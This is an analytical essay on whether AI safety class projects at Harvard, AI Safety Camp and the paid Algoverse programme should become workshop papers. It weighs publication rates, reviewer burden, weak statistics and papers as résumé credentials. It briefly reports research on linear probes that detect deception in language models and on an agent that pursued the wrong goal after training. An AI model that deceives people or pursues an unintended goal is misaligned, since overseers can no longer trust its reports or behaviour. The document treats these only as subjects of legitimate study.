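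A class paper helps the field when it changes what someone outside the class believes or does. Another researcher might reuse its control, narrow a published claim, or drop an idea that the students showed doesn't work. A citation is weaker evidence, since many citations appear in lists of related work. A *thin paper* is one whose claim is too small or too weakly tested to have any such effect. Among Harvard's projects, the introspection paper has most clearly helped the field, because researchers who later ran a test on 14 open models credited the students' design.

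### How many projects become papers

Three courses allow a rough count.

| Course | Groups | Known outcome | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shibaura, 2024 | 7 | One peer-reviewed paper at an ICLR workshop | 14% |
| University of Amsterdam, second year | 32 | Nine reports accepted by a reproducibility challenge | 28% |
| Harvard, autumn 2025 | 19 | At least three apparent preprints, with no review required | At least 16% |

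These shares measure different things, and the first, one success in seven, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 58%. The Amsterdam figure is the most reliable, but students there worked full-time for four weeks with much more supervision and earned a grade bonus for submitting. All three shares are probably higher than a typical course's, since teachers have more reason to write about a course that produced papers.

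An arXiv search for nine of the 19 Harvard projects found three apparent matches: the introspection paper by Hahami and colleagues, the paper by Liu and colleagues on faults in written reasoning, and a July 2026 preprint that seems to continue the project on optimised attack strings. The search found nothing for the other six, and the remaining ten projects are unchecked. If those ten did as well as the nine, about six of the 19 projects would have become preprints, but three matches in nine is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 70%. Most of Liu's co-authors work outside Harvard, so a strict count of the class's own papers would be two.

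A paper may exist even if a search doesn't find it. The introspection paper's title changed within three months, and others may have changed too. Harvard names the members of only ten projects, so the others can't be searched for by author. Some groups may have papers only on OpenReview, or may still be waiting for a decision. A preprint doesn't show that a workshop accepted the paper, and it is unclear whether any workshop has accepted one of the 19.

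The course staff could settle these questions by emailing each group after a year to ask whether it submitted its paper, where, and what happened. The work would take an afternoon, and if they published the answers, including those from groups that never submitted, other teachers would know what share of the projects became workshop papers.

### AI Safety Camp

Beginners also write alignment papers outside universities. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018 and awards no grades, puts participants into small teams, usually under a research lead or mentor. Most of the outputs it lists publicly for its first eight editions are blog posts. They account for 45 of the 62 entries, and the rest are eight pieces of software and nine papers. Two of the papers reached the main programme of a machine-learning conference, two appeared in journals, three went to workshops, one is a preprint and one was still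 a draft. The list leaves out teams that produced nothing, so it can't be used to calculate what share of teams produce a paper.

The camp's best-known result is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which a team of four wrote with Lee Sharkey and presented at ICML in 2022. Goal misgeneralisation means that a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran skilfully past it to the end. Researchers had argued about such failures in theory, and the team supplied working examples. It first published them as forum posts, which an alignment newsletter summarised and a YouTube channel explained in a video. The field gained by the standard above, because researchers still use the paper's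 term.

Some of the camp's papers took far longer than a term. Another team, which studied agents whose rewards depend on a prediction of what they will do, started in early 2018 and finished a paper in December 2020. NeurIPS 2021 accepted it as a spotlight. A count of papers a year after the camp would have missed it. Harvard's students handed in their projects only ten months ago, so their number of papers may also rise.

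The camp is unusually candid about how much credit it deserves for the work it lists. Its list includes an estimate that only about a quarter of the work on one post happened at the camp, and a comment that a participant would probably have written a similar amount without it. A course should also consider how much credit it deserves before it claims a paper. This would matter for Liu's paper, because the names of two of its authors, David Williams-King and Linh Le, also appear on a team in the camp's tenth edition, which ended months before Harvard's course began.

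That edition ran from January to April 2025, slightly longer than a university quarter. According to AI Safety Camp's summaries, one team tested whether linear probes can detect deception in language models. The team began in early January and submitted to a workshop in mid-February. The probes did about as well as a second language model acting as judge. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a similar result at about the same time. The team then spent two more months on sensitivity checks and further experiments.

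Camp teams reach a submission in six weeks, close to the length of a term project, but they start with a lead who brings the research question. Class groups may spend their first weeks looking for one, so a class can probably expect fewer papers in the same time.

### Checking other people's results

Rinberg's argument for class research is that universities are well placed to find out when published safety results fail to hold. Company researchers and doctoral students have less reason to do this work, because company researchers get credit for new methods and doctoral students have to show that their theses are original. A student in a class earns the same grade for a well-designed replication whether or not the original claim holds up.

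A project from the camp's tenth edition is a good example of what such a check can add. Earlier work had found signs that language models plan, meaning they choose a later word in advance and write towards it. One team built a partly automated way to tell planning from improvising and applied it to two versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as they solved programming problems. The model often improvised, even on tasks where researchers had reported planning in other models. The result is modest, but it is a reason not to assume that a finding about one model holds for another.

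Harvard's own list only partly supports the argument. Judging by the abstracts, about five of the 19 final projects set out to reproduce or stress-test published work, while about nine proposed something new, such as a detection method, a metric or a predictor. Everyone had replicated a paper at midterm, which is the kind of work Rinberg thinks the field lacks, but the public page shows only the final projects, and most of that work stayed in the classroom.

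Students need practice at having ideas, and someone could defend the nine papers on that basis. But they could get that practice, and learn from it, without sending the result to reviewers.

### The cost to reviewers

If all 19 Harvard groups had submitted to workshops, they would have needed 57 reviews. At an estimated two hours each, that comes to 114 hours of unpaid work by other researchers, slightly more than the roughly 105 hours the staff spend supervising the same groups with one meeting each.

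Those researchers don't have much time to spare. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, analysed more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and said that at least 53 contained citations made up by AI. Three or more reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero profits from such findings, but anyone can test its claim by checking whether the references exist. The 53 papers are only about one in a hundred, but they suggest that many reviewers don't open the sources even at the main conference, and workshops ask less of their reviewers.

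One reply is that a single class hardly matters, since nineteen papers would be about 2% of the 801 that the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received this summer. That is fair, but nearly everyone who submits also accounts for only a small share.

A better reply is for courses to contribute as many reviews as their papers use. Each paper gets three reviews, so a course that submits five papers would need to contribute fifteen. Undergraduates in their first research course aren't ready to write them, but teaching fellows often are, since most are doctoral students, a group that NeurIPS now relies on for reviewing. NeurIPS recommends that workshop reviewers take at most three papers each, so four fellows could write twelve reviews, enough for four submissions.

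### Fashionable topics and shallow tests

Class papers also tend to cover the same few subjects. At Harvard, four of the 19 projects dealt at least partly with whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, three with how fine-tuning changes a model's personality or emotional tone, and two with identifying which model wrote a text. Nearly half the projects were therefore on three topics, and professional researchers were working on all three at the same time. The staff are partly responsible, since model identification was on Rinberg's list of suggestions.

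Overlap between projects isn't always wasteful. The camp's team and Apollo Research independently reached similar conclusions about deception probes, which makes both results more believable. Four class projects on written reasoning could have supported each other in the same way if they had shared a measurement that let readers compare their results, but judging by their abstracts, they didn't. One used a game of Mafia, in which players lie about their roles, another put hints into prompts, a third varied how long a model could reason, and the fourth retrained models to be faulty.

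Shallow testing is a more serious complaint. One Harvard group asked whether the geometry of a model's *embedding space*, the numerical space in which it represents text, predicts when it will make things up. The students tested 10 models on 449 prompts and reported that two geometric properties were significant predictors, with p < 0.001. They called this "a form of geometric universality". But a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With 4,490 answers, a correlation r is significant at that level if

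|r| > 3.29 / √4490 ≈ 0.05

A correlation of 0.05 explains about 0.25% of the variation, which is too little to help predict hallucinations. The effect may well be larger, but the abstract doesn't give its size. The formula also treats the answers as independent, although all ten models answered the same prompts.

Another group built a system that tells GPT-4.1 from Llama 3.2 3B with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 is a large commercial model, while Llama 3.2 3B is small enough to run on a laptop. A few hard arithmetic questions might separate them just as well, and readers need that comparison to judge whether the system is better than a simple test.

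Defenders can answer that workshops exist for small, unfinished work, and that ICLR even encourages a track for it. This answers complaints about size well, because a small experiment doesn't have to be thin. The test that corrected the introspection paper's first claim was part of an experiment with 4,000 runs of the model, compared with 770,000 for the students' localisation experiment. Liu and colleagues used only three kinds of puzzle, but they chose ones that a small model solved less than 20% of the time without written reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it, so a test of whether a model needs its reasoning had an effect to detect. Both the test and the choice of puzzles took thought but little computing. The defence doesn't excuse a short paper for having no baseline.

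### Papers as credentials

Some people write papers mainly to have them on a résumé. The extreme case is Algoverse, a company that mentors students through AI research. *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* (Landymore, Futurism) summarises a Guardian report on the company from December 2025. Students pay $3,325 for a 12-week online programme, during which the company expects them to submit work to AI conferences. Its founder, Kevin Zhu, had recently finished a bachelor's degree at the University of California, Berkeley. He claimed 113 AI papers that year, 89 of them at NeurIPS. Many of his co-authors were Algoverse students.

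Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster" and said that Zhu "could not have possibly meaningfully contributed" to them. Farid was also fairly convinced that the work was "vibe coding", or using AI tools to build software quickly, but Landymore's summary includes no evidence for this. Zhu would neither confirm nor deny that AI had written the papers. He told the Guardian that his teams used "standard productivity tools" such as spellcheckers and reference managers, and sometimes language models for copy-editing or clarity.

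The range of subjects adds to the doubts. *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers* (General, 2026) mentions papers on finding nomadic herders in sub-Saharan Africa, assessing skin lesions and translating Indonesian dialects. Researchers who know these areas say each normally needs specialist knowledge and its own carefully prepared data. Zhu points out that organisations such as OpenAI, Google and Stanford have cited the work. Farid and others caution that a paper can be cited before anyone has tested its results.

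Whether one person can contribute to 113 papers depends on what counts as a contribution. Supervising a ten-week class project takes an estimated ten hours or so per group, so 113 projects would take about 28 full-time weeks. One energetic person could give that many teams light supervision in a year. But medical journals' rules for authorship require more than supervision, and it is hard to see how anybody could meet them at a rate of one paper every three days, on topics as different as dermatology and dialects.

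In a post dated 27 October, Algoverse (2025) counts 60 unique papers by 230 students at NeurIPS 2025 "so far", up from seven papers the year before. The post's list has 63 entries, but nine are repeats, leaving 54 different papers. The company calls the list ongoing, which may explain the gap. Later acceptances may also account for much of the difference between 60 and Zhu's 89, and he may have counted a paper once for each workshop that accepted it.

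The company's description of the papers is more misleading than the count. The post says NeurIPS accepted them and calls NeurIPS the most prestigious conference in the field. But it groups them under headings such as "Mechanistic Interpretability", "Reliable ML" and "Urban AI Systems", which look like workshop names. Workshops run their own, lighter review, and an admissions officer who doesn't know that could easily mistake one of these for a main conference paper.

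The same confusion affects the criticism. Landymore writes that people like Zhu are responsible for the overwhelming volume at NeurIPS, where submissions rose from fewer than 10,000 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025. Even if the 2025 total included all 89 papers, they would be 0.4% of it. If they were workshop papers, the total probably didn't include them, though the workshop organisers still had to find reviewers for them.

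Some of the papers may be strong. Four of the 54 earned spotlights at their workshops, and one of those, on how models develop broad misalignment, also earned a talk. The students may also have learned a lot. Algoverse says that the previous year's authors went on to Stanford, Berkeley and other leading universities, but it doesn't say how many students enrolled, how many submitted papers without success, or where those students ended up. Students who can afford the fee and finish the programme might have done well without it.

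Credentials also lose value when many people can get them. Farid says he now advises his students not to go into AI research, partly because good work there is so hard to do and to notice. An admissions committee that has grown suspicious of workshop papers may discount all of them, including one that took a student months of careful work.

### Where a course differs

Class groups are much like Algoverse teams. Algoverse averages just under four students per paper, and Harvard about three and a half per project. Algoverse's twelve weeks fall between a quarter and a semester, and students in both worked on sycophancy and the faithfulness of written reasoning. The important differences are in what the organisers gain when a paper is accepted.

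Algoverse students pay for help with a paper, and the company advertises its number of acceptances, whereas university students pay for a course and can pass it with a good report that they never submit to a workshop. Barak and Rinberg did not put their names on either of the two Harvard preprints whose authors are known, while the founder of Algoverse has co-authored papers with many of his customers. A company that advertises acceptances also has less reason to publish failures than a course, which loses no business by doing so. Harvard's page includes a project whose abstract describes its effect as "fragile".

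These differences come from incentives, so a university can lose them if its incentives change. Giving a grade bonus for submission is a small step towards rewarding papers, as is advertising a class's acceptances or adding the teacher to every group's author list. One test is what would happen to a group that did excellent work and then decided not to submit. In a healthy course the group would lose nothing, whereas an Algoverse team would have missed the programme's main aim.

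### Making submission optional and rare

Under a stricter policy, every group would write a report, the course would post the reports of students who agree, and only a few would go to workshops.

Optional submission is easy to defend, because students can refuse without losing marks and nobody sends reviewers a paper that its authors don't care about. But confident students volunteer more readily. Nearly every group at Amsterdam submitted, though the bonus surely helped. A student who doesn't know any researchers may not realize that a class report is good enough to submit, so staff can write to the groups with strong work and tell them.

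The best argument for making such papers rare is that the two Harvard projects whose later versions are easiest to compare both revised a main conclusion within about three months of the course deadline. The introspection group replaced its headline claim between December and March. The abstract of Liu's paper on Harvard's page says that the signs of faulty reasoning are clearest early in training, so the tests work best as an early warning. The February preprint reports that the signs emerge at different speeds for different faults and advises developers to monitor the whole of training. Two cases are few, but they suggest that groups which submit straight after term would often ask reviewers to judge claims that the groups will soon change.

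A fixed quota would be a mistake, however. Staff who could send only three papers might choose the most exciting results, and in December the introspection paper's claim was more exciting than its correction. They might also overlook courses like Shibaura's, where a plan with no experiments led to a workshop paper. It seems better to allow any paper that meets these conditions: the group has finished its controls, somebody outside it has read the final version, the students can name a researcher who would do something differently because of the result, and the fellows have time to review other papers in return. The last condition would limit a class of Harvard's size to about four papers.

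Replications that don't meet the conditions alone could go into one joint paper. Harvard's midterm replications would have suited this, since about 20 groups sharing five papers makes roughly four groups for each. When k groups measure the same effect with equal precision, the standard error of their average is

s_pooled = s / √k

so four groups would halve it. The differences between the groups' results would show how much the original finding depends on the model or the prompt, which a single group can't learn in a term. The paper would need three reviews instead of sixty. To make it work, the teacher would have to fix the measurement in advance and let students vary only the model or the prompt. Someone would also have to write the paper after the grades were in, and get up to 65 authors to read and approve it.
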